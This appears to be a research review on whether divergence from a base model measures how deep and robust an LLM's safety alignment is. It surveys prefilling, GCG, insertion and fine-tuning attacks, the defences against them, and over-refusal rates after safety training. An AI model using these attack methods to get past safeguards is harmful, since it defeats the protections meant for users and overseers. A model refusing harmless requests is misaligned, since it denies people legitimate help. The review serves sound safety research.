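The main conclusion holds without the approximation. If training could choose any distribution, the exact optimum would multiply the base probability of each complete response by e^(−λ · harm) and rescale the results to add up to one. In the example, every response that begins with "Sure" has the same harm, so their probabilities would all shrink by the same factor. After "Sure", the model would therefore continue exactly as the base model does. This optimum can resemble Qi and colleagues' extreme case, a model whose safety depends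 entirely on its first token.

Young also assumes that the opening determines how harmful a response is, which is only roughly true of real models. In Qi and colleagues' test of fixed openings, a few tokens largely determined the outcome, but it could still vary considerably after a two-word opening such as "I cannot". The horizon also varies between requests, and the analysis treats each request separately, with no rule for combining them into a single measure of depth. The analysis also takes the harm score as given. In practice, a reward model supplies that score, which may depend mostly on the opening even when the rest of the response matters.

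The main proof treats each position as if it had its own adjustable parameters, but a language model uses the same weights at every position. A change that makes "I cannot" more likely at the start therefore also alters later predictions. This matters for reading divergence profiles, because late divergence can be above zero even though nothing in training rewarded a change there. In an appendix, Young proves that this incidental change is uncorrelated with expected harm past the horizon, since expected harm no longer varies there.

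Young therefore predicts that ordinary aligned models will differ measurably from their base models late in a harmful response, but will be hardly more likely to recover. In that case, nonzero late divergence would not be evidence of deep alignment. A researcher could test the prediction by measuring divergence and the probability of recovery at each position, but the paper reports no experiments. The prediction could also be wrong if shared weights carry a learned tendency to refuse from the first position to later ones. Some of the late divergence would then reflect an ability to recover.

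### The cost of teaching a model to recover

Young's remedy is to add a term to the training objective that penalises the model for failing to recover from harmful openings, which come from a separate source. At each position, the penalty is proportional to the probability that the model's next token is not a recovery token, such as "Sorry". The penalty's strength at position t is β = μγᵗ⁻¹, where μ sets the overall strength and γ, which is at most 1, makes later positions count less.

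Past the harm horizon this problem has an exact solution. If the base model's recovery probability is p₀, the trained model's is

σ( logit(p₀) + β )

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The penalty simply adds β to the log-odds of recovery. Starting from a 1% chance, a β of 4.6 gives 50% and a β of 6.8 gives 90%. If the base model's chance is one in a million, reaching 50% takes a β of about 13.8.

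The solution multiplies the probability of every recovery token by the same factor and leaves the proportions within each group unchanged. The resulting divergence equals the refusal part of the earlier bound, so raising the probability of recovery from 1% to 90% requires exactly 3.82 nats. Among models trained this way from the same starting probability, greater late divergence would always mean a higher chance of recovery. Divergence would be a valid measure for these models because the training method would rule out every other reason for it to rise.

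The solution also shows how far into a response the protection extends. With μ = 10, γ = 0.98 and a base recovery probability of at least 1%, the guaranteed chance of recovery at each token stays above 50% for 39 tokens. Doubling μ extends this by only about 34 tokens. With γ = 1, the guarantee never fades, provided μ is at least 4.6 in this example, but the total divergence grows without limit as responses get longer. Young expects that growth to reduce the model's fluency or knowledge somewhat.

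These guarantees are about tokens, which are an imperfect sign of recovery. Young's examples of recovery tokens include "I", and a model can write "I" or even "Sorry" and then continue the harmful answer. The result also assumes that training can set the probabilities after each opening separately. A real model has limited capacity and must generalise from the harmful openings it saw in training to those an attacker chooses.

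### Predictable text as another cause

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) explains shallow alignment without relying on the concept of harm. The argument covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, in which the model learns from responses it did not write. Once a refusal has begun, a pretrained model can already predict most of what follows. It therefore learns little from those later tokens, and training mainly changes its predictions for the tokens that start the refusal.

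They call this tendency to carry on in the same direction autoregressive consistency. Its strict form requires the base model to give each next token of a training response a probability above 1 − ε after some position. They prove that the next-token probabilities then respond only weakly to changes in the weights, by at most a constant times √(2ε). Later positions therefore receive small updates, remain predictable, and receive small updates again at the next step. With a small enough learning rate and a fixed number of steps, predictions at these positions are still close to the base model's when training ends.

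Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's probability for the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They consider values around 0.5 high for open-ended text, because many wordings would do equally well. But with ε = 0.5 the bound becomes the constant times 1, which is too loose to rule out substantial late updates. They acknowledge that the measurements support only a softer version of the assumption. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it for these models.

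Under either explanation, the model has low late divergence and is vulnerable to prefilling because its training gives it no practice at recovering from a harmful opening. Raising the divergence in some other way wouldn't provide that practice.

### Refusal as a state the model can't leave

Depth can also be defined without comparison to a base model. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each state is the text so far, and each new token moves the model to another state. The paper measures safety by the probability that the model ever reaches a harmful state.

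Suppose that at every step a model has a 10% chance of reaching harm, a 20% chance of refusing permanently and a 70% chance of carrying on undecided. Its chance of eventually reaching harm is 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or one third. If training raises the chance of refusing to 40% at each step, and so lowers the chance of carrying on to 50%, the chance of eventually reaching harm falls to 0.1/(1 − 0.5), or one fifth. Kao and colleagues' formula uses matrices to do the same calculation for any number of states. They call a model safely aligned only if this probability is low from every state that could lead to harm. Those states include half-written harmful answers, so refusing at the start is not enough to meet the definition.

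Kao and colleagues' main theorem concerns how much training makes refusal permanent. They represent each training step as a small addition to the probability of staying in a refusal state, with later steps adding less. After enough steps, the chance of leaving that state falls below a chosen level δ. In their example, a model starts with a 0.7 probability of staying in refusal, each step adds 90% as much as the one before, and 65 steps bring the chance of leaving below 1%. The arithmetic needs a correction, because these additions would raise the probability of staying in refusal above 1.4. The researchers rescale the probabilities in their numerical experiments to prevent this.

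A 1% chance of leaving a refusal is also a weak guarantee if it applies at every token, because the model then has a 63% chance of leaving the refusal within the next 100 tokens. Elsewhere, the paper avoids this problem by assuming that a model never leaves a refusal once it has started refusing, but that assumption fails if an attacker can edit the response.

Divergence from the base model doesn't appear in any of these theorems. The base model matters only as the starting point for training, and a chance of recovery counts equally whether it came from pretraining or later training. Two models can therefore have the same depth but very different divergences.

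Kao and colleagues also show that a group of models can be safer than its members. Under majority voting, keeping the overall risk below 10% requires each of five models to have a risk of at most about 2%, but with 25 models each can have a risk of about 29%. Voting makes the system more robust without changing any single model's divergence. But the calculation assumes that the models fail independently, and models with similar training may well fail on the same attacks.

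Their experiments test the training method more than the theory. On Gemma 2B, the average safety score was 0.35 without alignment, 0.42 with refusals at the start of training responses and 0.46 with refusals at varied depths. Their own scheme, which rotates the order of phrases in the training data, scored 0.61. A model with only one billion parameters judged the answers. A later version of the paper, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, reports that the scheme improved safety scores on six models.

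### Why divergence doesn't fix the cost of fine-tuning

All of these results concern a model whose weights are fixed, but an attacker who fine-tunes the model changes the weights. A model that diverges more from its base model doesn't necessarily take more training steps to bring back, because the number of steps depends on how outputs respond to changes in the weights, and divergence only compares the outputs.

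Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse this response to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can damage safety. They measure the damage as the divergence between the aligned model and its fine-tuned version on text that represents the desired behaviour. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, this is approximately

damage ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sharply the model's outputs change in each direction of weight space. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, moving the weights by 0.1 costs 0.5 nats in the first direction and 0.00005 nats in the second. The same distance in the weights can thus do ten thousand times as much damage.

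Springer and colleagues assume that a few steep directions carry most of a model's safety. They also assume that harmless fine-tuning starts out almost at right angles to these directions, but that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends its path towards them. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t · g + (t²/2) · (∇g)g + smaller terms

where g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss. The first term hardly touches the steep directions, so movement along them comes mainly from the second and grows as t². Damage grows as the square of that movement, or t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply early damage by 16, and a model could seem unaffected for a while before its safety collapsed.

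The published proof doesn't fully establish the fourth-power law because it leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small and could cancel the effect. Experiments give the general picture some support. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated how much each weight change overlapped with the steep directions. When they trained all the weights, greater overlap generally went with more harmful answers, although one of the most damaging datasets was an exception. When they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, they found no clear relation.

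The same data could also have very different effects on different models. The researchers scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 school mathematics problems raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.63 but left Llama-3.2-3B at about 1.1. In this account, the damage depends on the curvature around the aligned model and the direction in which the new data pushes it, and the calculation does not include distance from the pretrained model.

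Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, show directly that identical outputs don't imply an identical cost. For an idealised smooth loss, the best method that uses only gradients comes within ε of the minimum after about

√(2L/ε) · (distance in the weights to the target)

steps, where L measures the curvature of the attacker's loss. A developer can change L without changing what the model does. As a simple example, replace a weight w with 1,000w and follow it with a new layer that multiplies by 0.001. The output is the same, but adding just 0.001 to the new layer's weight now doubles it. An attacker must take much smaller steps or risk wrecking the model.

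Rosati and colleagues applied this idea to Llama-3.1-8B by enlarging the strongest components of a few weight matrices and adding layers that compensate. In separate tests, multipliers as high as a billion changed scores on general benchmarks by at most one point. Without the change, fine-tuning on harmful data reached the attackers' target in 40 to 293 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of one million, every attempt broke the model instead. Smaller multipliers can speed up attacks that use adaptive optimisers, the usual choice for language models. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the change can undo it by making the model larger.

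The compensating layers leave the outputs essentially unchanged, so the original and modified models have the same divergence from the pretrained model at every token. No function of that divergence could distinguish them, even though one loses its safety training within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning and the other resists ordinary fine-tuning.

A gap like this can also arise unintentionally. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares a model that learned some unwanted material with an "oracle" that never saw it. The researchers trained the first model to match the oracle's outputs until the divergence between them was close to zero. When they then fine-tuned both on the unwanted material, the matched model learned it significantly faster than the oracle. A randomly initialised model trained to match the same oracle did not show this speed-up. The experiment concerns knowledge,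 not refusal, but safety training also changes a model's outputs without necessarily removing the old behaviour from its weights. If that behaviour remains, a few steps of fine-tuning may bring it back, however far the outputs have moved from the pretrained model's.

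## Training experiments that raise the divergence

If divergence from the base model makes safety training robust, raising it should make attacks fail more often. Several groups have raised divergence late in harmful responses, and prefilling attacks on their models succeeded much less often. This is the strongest evidence for the measure. However, each method also changed what the model does after a harmful opening, and that change could explain the robustness by itself.

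### Training on recovery examples

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to switch to refusing after starting a harmful answer. They collected 256 harmful instructions, mostly from an existing set that testers had written to provoke bad behaviour, and made sure that none appeared in their test benchmarks. For each instruction, they generated a refusal with the original chat model and a harmful answer with a jailbroken copy of it. A recovery example consists of the instruction, the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and then the refusal. In one example, the harmful answer breaks off during the first step of bomb-making instructions and is followed by "I cannot fulfill your request".

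The training minimised

0.2 · average of [ −ln P(refusal | instruction, first k harmful tokens) ] + 0.8 · average of [ −ln P(usual answer | harmless instruction) ]

The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model learns to produce the refusal and not the text before it. The number of harmful tokens, k, was zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The other term in the loss uses the original model's answers to harmless instructions to discourage changes elsewhere. Training took ten passes through the safety examples, or about 160 steps.

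Afterwards the model diverged much more from the pretrained model at later positions in harmful answers. It lost little of its general usefulness. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its resistance to attack improved on every test:

| Attack | Benchmark | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
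| Prefilling, 10 tokens | HEx-PHI | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | HEx-PHI | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

On HEx-PHI, the only benchmark that covers all three attacks, the success rate fell by more than 90% for prefilling, about 80% for sampling and 50% for GCG. The training helped most against prefilling, the attack that most resembles the recovery examples. The result on MaliciousInstruct shows that the size of the gain also depends on the requests. The GCG figures are close to a worst case, because Qi and colleagues ran the attack ten times on each model and averaged the three most successful runs. GCG may also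 be harder to recover from because its suffix stays in the model's context throughout the response.

The gain against sampling attacks suggests that the model learned something more general than resistance to prefilling, since those attacks don't supply a harmful opening. But half of the training was on ordinary refusals, which could also have made harmful openings rarer. Training another copy on the same 256 refusals with k always at zero would separate the two effects. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* made a similar comparison using DPO. Models trained without harmful openings tended to become more vulnerable as the prefill lengthened, which suggests that the openings matter.

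### Penalising the tokens that the base model prefers

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* raised the divergence without further training. Its method, a form of contrastive decoding, runs the aligned and base models side by side and looks for base-favoured tokens at each step. It lowers the aligned model's logit for each one, meaning its raw score before conversion to a probability, by

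α · (base logit − aligned logit)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If a token's logit is 5 under the base model and 4 under the aligned model, an α of 2 lowers the aligned logit to 2. The gap between the models triples.

In the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B chat model, divergence on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 nats at the start of the response to about 0.5 later on. In the model trained with the penalty, it fell from about 10 nats to about 6. The success rate of a four-token prefilling attack dropped from 47.5% without the penalty to 0.2% with it. Scores on eight of nine general benchmarks changed by at most 1.2 points, while the score on ToxiGen, a toxic-language test, fell from 53.3 to 48.6.

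The method raises divergence by construction, so these figures do not show that divergence produces safety. Only the fall in attack success is evidence about safety. The method most reduces the probability of the tokens that the aligned model already avoids most, compared with the base model. This moves the output further from the base model in the direction in which it already differed, and it would do so even in text unrelated to safety, such as a recipe.

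That fall probably depends on the direction of the change. As a simplified example, suppose that after a harmful opening the base model has a 1% chance of turning to a refusal, and that safety training has raised this to 5.5%. Doubling the shift in log-odds gives a 25% chance, and quadrupling it gives 92%, so the penalty can turn a weak tendency to recover into a strong one. But if training had slightly lowered the chance of refusal, the same penalty would lower it further and the divergence would still rise. A simple test would be to apply the method to an unaligned control, whose divergence would rise although it has little refusal behaviour to amplify.

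Refusing can also account for only part of such a large divergence. If the base model has a 1% chance of refusing, always refusing adds only ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 nats. The most frequent base-favoured tokens are mostly punctuation, special formatting tokens and common words, which suggests that some of the rest comes from these.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment* treats base-favoured tokens as signs that safety training is incomplete. However, a token that training has successfully suppressed also fits the definition. In the earlier example, training made "Sure" base-favoured by cutting its probability from 0.80 to 0.01. Since probabilities add up to one, any change in a model's predictions makes some tokens base-favoured. In the paper's own experiments, base-favoured tokens became more frequent after further training designed to complete the model's safety learning, and the paper counts this increase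 as a success.

That further training was meant to build the effect into the weights, so that nobody would have to run two models at once. The model learned to imitate a teacher whose logits were 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. An extra penalty reduced the logits of the 100 most base-favoured tokens in harmful contexts. The training data were 330 harmful instructions with answers and 5,000 mathematics problems, with no recovery examples. The researchers then attacked four models by prefilling a complete harmful opening:

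| Model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, recovery-example training did almost as well, with an attack success rate of 0.8%. A model can evidently become much harder to prefill without training on examples that refuse partway through a harmful answer. But the teacher amplifies whatever safety training had already changed, including any slight tendency to recover, so the experiment still doesn't test divergence alone. The reduction in attack success also varied widely, from 98% on Llama 2 to 48% on Qwen 2.5. Divergence profiles of all four models would show whether the smaller reduction went with a smaller rise in divergence.

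### High divergence only on harmful requests

Sun and colleagues used a method called SAVeR² to raise divergence on safety data but not on general data. It starts with brief fine-tuning on 100 prompts, followed by reinforcement learning with GPT-4o as the grader. The model earns rewards for recognising harmful intent, keeping both its reasoning and its answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and offering useful alternatives when it refuses.

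The low divergence on general data is partly a result of how the method combines its updates. Each step calculates one gradient for safety, g_s, and another for mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, g_r. If they conflict, so that g_s · g_r is negative, the method replaces the safety gradient with

g_s − ( (g_s · g_r) / |g_r|² ) · g_r

The correction removes the part of the safety gradient that would damage reasoning. For example, if the safety gradient g_s is (1, −1) and the reasoning gradient g_r is (0, 1), the corrected safety gradient is (1, 0).

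The resulting models did very well on jailbreak tests. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of safe responses on the StrongREJECT benchmark rose from 52.1% to 99.0% for plain requests and from 48.6% to 100% under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. On AdvBench, SAVeR² withstood 96% of GCG attacks, compared with 84% for STAR-1, a rival method that fine-tunes models on examples of safety reasoning. None of these attacks prefills the response, though, so they don't test depth directly.

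Low divergence on general data also doesn't show that the change affects only harmful requests. Sun and colleagues tested harmless prompts, many of which superficially resemble harmful ones. The original model wrongly refused 4.7% of them on average. The rate rose to 47.7% after safety training, and was still 22.3% when they added training against needless refusals. This side effect could be absent from a profile on ordinary mathematics and coding problems.

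Their ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, could test the measure better. Removing the reward for avoiding harmful content lowered the safety score from 99.6% to 78.2% on StrongREJECT and from 98.4% to 66.4% on WildJailbreak. The weakened model had the same warm-up and the other rewards for safety reasoning, so its response format should be similar to the full model's. If late divergence tracks robustness and not just format, it should be clearly lower in the weakened model.

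### Separating divergence from recovery

No published experiment here changes the divergence while keeping the other effects of safety training fixed, but two studies allow more informative comparisons.

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* compared several training methods on the same models. Its own method, W-DOOR, combines recovery examples with a penalty on harmful answers and gives extra weight to tokens such as "cannot" that turn a response towards refusal. Representation rerouting, one of the methods it tested for comparison, instead disrupts the internal activations that harmful content produces. The attack success rates on Llama-3-8B were:

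| Method | Divergence at later tokens | Prefilling | GCG | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None, as the reference | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| DPO | Low | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with recovery examples | Higher | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
| W-DOOR | Highest | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% |
| Representation rerouting | Not given | 33.8% | 4.5% | 21.3% |

Among the methods with a known divergence profile, those with greater late divergence resisted prefilling better. The paper concludes that stronger robustness requires a model to deviate further from the unaligned one. The results for the other attacks support this less well. DPO did slightly better than supervised fine-tuning against GCG, even though its divergence was mainly in the first few tokens. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, DPO again did slightly better against GCG (14.8% vs. 15.6%) and clearly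 better against multi-turn attacks (44.6% vs. 50.5%), but worse against prefilling. Of the four defences, representation rerouting was the weakest against prefilling and the strongest against the other two attacks.

The researchers also measured these profiles on their training data, so the high late divergence in the recovery-trained models partly shows that they had learned those particular examples. The paper explains the difference between DPO and supervised fine-tuning more directly by how much probability each model gives to safe tokens after a harmful opening. DPO left that probability lower than it was in the starting model. That probability is much closer to a measure of recovery than divergence is, and researchers can calculate it from the same model outputs.

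*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* comes closer to raising the measure without recovery training. The researchers took three models whose safety behaviour had been removed and trained them with DPO on pairs of complete responses, one safe and one unsafe. Their staged version starts with easy pairs, moves on to harder ones, and replaces DPO's reference model with the current model at the end of each stage. DPO's updates get smaller as a model moves away from its reference, so resetting the reference lets the model move further. The staged and unstaged versions used the same data and, on two of the three models, the same number of training steps.

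The study measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 nats with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Attacks also succeeded less often:

| Model | Prefilling, ordinary DPO | Prefilling, staged | GCG, ordinary DPO | GCG, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.6% | 29.1% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
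| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 31.6% | 13.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 2.7% |

This is good evidence that recovery examples aren't the only way to change late predictions and resist prefilling. But the staged models were also safer without an attack, with an average harmful response rate of 9.9% on three benchmarks, compared with 23.5% for ordinary DPO. More effective safety training overall could have produced both the late suppression and the resistance to attack.

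The effect of suppression also varied between models. Total suppression roughly tripled on all three, but prefilling success fell by 30% on Llama 3, 55% on Yi and 61% on Qwen. Prefilling still worked on 15% to 29% of requests, which is surprisingly high given that a reduction of 9 nats makes a token about 8,000 times less likely. One likely reason is that the measure covers only the wording of particular unsafe answers, and a model can avoid that wording but still give equally harmful instructions.

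The same study could support a much better test of dose. It includes 45 models trained on the same data, covering three starting models, five training methods and three random seeds. Measuring late divergence in all 45 would show whether it predicts attack success within and across model families. The relation would probably differ between attacks. Curri-DPO, one of the other methods, lowered prefilling success on Qwen from 60.0% to 43.0% but left GCG success slightly higher, at 34.3%.

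*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* also raises divergence without recovery examples. It adjusts the logits of a whole response together, using the gradient of

ln P(response under the reference model) + α · reward

A reward model therefore supplies the information about what is safe, and divergence is a cost, as it is in preference training.

The clearest case of raising divergence without adding safety training is still the formatting prompt that Ma and colleagues used, which left the model easy to attack by prefilling. This result suggests that high divergence is not enough to make a model robust, although changing the prompt may not have the same effect as changing the weights.

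A small change to Qi and colleagues' recipe would give a closer comparison. Researchers could keep the same instructions and harmful openings but replace each refusal with a continuation of the answer in French. This would train a control model to diverge sharply from the base model partway through a response without teaching it to refuse. They could then adjust the amount of training until the control and the recovery-trained model had the same divergence late in the response. If prefilling succeeded much more often on the control, the robustness would come from the refusals rather than the divergence.

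The opposite comparison would hold recovery fixed and vary the divergence. Young's recovery penalty raises the chance of refusal from 1% to 90% with only 3.82 nats of divergence. A researcher could increase such a model's divergence by changing its style or formatting, then repeat the attacks. If they succeeded as often as before, the extra divergence would not have made the model more robust to them.

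### Training for divergence itself

Developers who saw late divergence as proof of safety might train for it directly. On harmful text, a model maximises divergence at each position by putting all its probability on the token that the base model considers least likely, which makes the divergence ln(1/base probability). A refusal with a base probability of 1% yields 4.6 nats, while a stray symbol with a base probability of one in a billion yields 20.7. Training would therefore favour the symbol over the refusal, and a model could score very well by scattering such symbols through a readable set of dangerous instructions.

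A penalty for unnatural text would rule out this crude solution but leave many others, such as unusual formatting or a switch to another language. There are already signs that pushing a model further can harm its performance. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* shortened each stage of training on Yi from five passes to four because five slightly reduced the quality of the model's responses. Pathmanathan and Huang's preference for high-divergence responses also reduced performance in mathematics and general knowledge.

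Recovery-example training avoids the perverse incentive because it rewards the refusal itself. The divergence rises as a result, but the training rewards only changes that make the refusal more likely. However, it rewards recovery only from the kinds of harmful opening that developers thought to include.

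## Attacks during generation on deeply aligned models

An attacker can use harmful openings much longer than any in the training data, or insert harmful text into the middle of a refusal. Several groups have tried such attacks on models trained on recovery examples. Others have tested reasoning models, whose further training may have moved them far from their pretrained versions. The attacks often worked on both kinds of model. Most of these studies didn't measure divergence, so they provide more evidence about deep alignment than about whether divergence is a valid measure of robustness.

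### Longer harmful openings

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested whether models recover from much longer prefills than earlier studies had used. They fine-tuned a GPT model until it gave harmful answers, averaging over 3,500 tokens, to every request in four benchmarks. They then prefilled other models with the beginnings of these answers, from tens to thousands of tokens long, and checked the next 50 tokens each model generated for a refusal.

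On AdvBench, several aligned models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, refused nearly all plain requests but fewer than 10% after a prefill of 25 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood longer prefills but refused fewer than 25% of requests after 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe it as deeply aligned, but they did not measure its divergence from its pretrained model. Nobody outside Anthropic could measure this, because the company publishes neither model's weights.

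Two of the models, versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B, had received the kind of recovery training that Qi and colleagues introduced, with harmful openings of up to about 100 tokens. The Gemma version still refused about 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. After 500, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the original Gemma model refused at most 1.3% of the time. Recovery training therefore still helped at lengths far beyond those it had covered, but it became less reliable as the harmful text got longer.

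Recovery training helped much less against AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the request but doesn't tamper with the response. AutoDAN succeeded on 94% of requests to the recovery-trained Gemma model and 92% of requests to the original. The recovery-trained model could have switched to a refusal at any point in these responses but almost never did. Recovery training did make Llama 2 more robust to such attacks, but the model also refused more harmless requests.

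A divergence profile might not distinguish a model that usually fails this test from one that nearly always recovers, because small differences at each token add up. If the pretrained model has a 0.01% chance of switching to a refusal at each token, a model that refuses within 50 tokens 40% of the time adds only about 0.04 nats of divergence per token, and one that refuses 95% of the time adds about 0.31.

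Zhang and colleagues' own defence uses the assistant header, the special tokens that mark the start of a chat model's turn. At regular intervals, the system copies the conversation, adds the header again to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If the model refuses, the system stops the original response. With this check, the original Gemma model refused 79% to 94% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time.

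A second version of the defence applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at the inserted header. It caught at least 99.7% of the 500-token prefills on Gemma, and flagged fewer than 2% of harmless requests on each of eight benchmarks. It also held up better than recovery training when the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on harmless instructions. After 50 steps, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate at 100 tokens had fallen from 90% to 10%, while the classifier still caught over 99% of prefills after 1,000 steps.

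Neither version of the defence changes the model's weights. Gemma therefore has the same divergence profile on a harmful answer with or without the check, although its refusal rate is close to zero without it and about 80% or more with it. The refusals come from the original model, so it had a strong tendency to refuse that a profile on uninterrupted harmful text would miss. This is true even if one attributes the robustness to the surrounding system, not the model, on the grounds that anyone who runs the model on their own machine can remove the check.

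### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Lyu and colleagues argue that models tend to continue whatever they have begun. If so, a model should continue a harmful passage wherever it appears. To test this, the researchers cut off a refusal at a random point, added the beginning of a harmful answer and let the model carry on. This random insertion attack succeeded on more than 75% of the HEx-PHI requests for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. Ten harmful tokens could be enough to turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

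They also trained three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data. One learned ordinary refusals. The second learned to refuse after a harmful opening of 50 tokens, which is close to Qi and colleagues' recipe. The third learned to return to a refusal after 50 harmful tokens had interrupted it. The attack success rates, by the length of the harmful text, were:

| Training | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens | Prefilling, 25 tokens | Prefilling, 100 tokens |
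|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from insertions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

The model trained on ordinary refusals was as easy to attack after it had begun to refuse as it was at the start of its response. This is hard to explain if safety depends only on the first few tokens, because those tokens were already a refusal. The most recent text seems to have mattered more than the opening.

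Training on harmful openings only partly protected against insertions. It cut the success rate of 25-token insertions from 76.6% to 18.4%, still almost five times the rate for prefills of the same length. The gap was wider on Llama-3.1-8B, where insertions succeeded 18.3% of the time and prefills 1.3%. Training on insertions nearly eliminated successful insertion attacks. On Llama 2, it also protected against prefilling almost as well as training on harmful openings did. It protected less well on Gemma-2-9B, where 25-token prefills succeeded on 13.8% of requests after training on insertions, compared with 7.1% after training on harmful openings. Evidently, a model can learn to recover in one situation without learning to recover equally well in another.

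To choose where to insert the harmful text during training, Lyu and colleagues tried 32 random positions and took the one with the highest value of

margin = average log-probability of the harmful continuation − average log-probability of the likeliest refusal

Both averages are per token. If the harmful continuation averages −0.7 and the most likely of four stock refusals averages −2.3, the margin is 1.6, and the model strongly favours continuing. Unlike divergence, the margin directly compares the harmful continuation with a refusal and doesn't need a base model.

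The insertion-trained model also resisted attacks on the request. On 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, GCG succeeded against it 2.5% of the time and against the original chat model 34.5% of the time. Lyu and colleagues don't report results for these attacks on the model trained on harmful openings, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the insertions.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers usually train them either by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers or by distillation (fine-tuning a smaller model on a stronger model's reasoning). This extra training often weakens safety, although we might expect it to help if distance from the pretrained model protected safety.

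In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 open models from 13 families and found that distillation generally weakened safety. In one attack, they ended a harmful request with text imitating the start of a model's reasoning. This succeeded on 7.9% of AdvBench requests to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and on 58.6% after distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

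In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which distilled models lose their tendency to refuse. They compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families, and tracked how strongly each model's activations pointed along refusal directions. The distilled models remained partly in line with the chat models while reading a harmful request, but their refusal signal dropped sharply at the first token of the response.

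Forcing the response to begin with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", cut the share of harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% on the distilled Llama 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% on the distilled Qwen 7B model. Despite their further training, the safety of these models still depended heavily on one token. Yang and colleagues found that the models nearly always began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they then refused, and suggest that these openings contribute to the problem.

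Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a similar drop at the end of the reasoning. They trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off, then fell abruptly in the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. Both studies included the distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B models. Their results are compatible if the refusal signal is weak at the start, recovers as the model reasons about the request, and collapses again just before the answer.

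Neither study measured how far its models had moved from their pretrained versions, and long training doesn't guarantee a large distance. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on checkable problems often left the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model close to zero at more than 80% of token positions, and sometimes at more than 98%. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions. A large distance is therefore plausible for the distilled models, which learned by supervised fine-tuning, but it shouldn't be assumed for models trained by reinforcement learning. The distance may also differ on harmful text.

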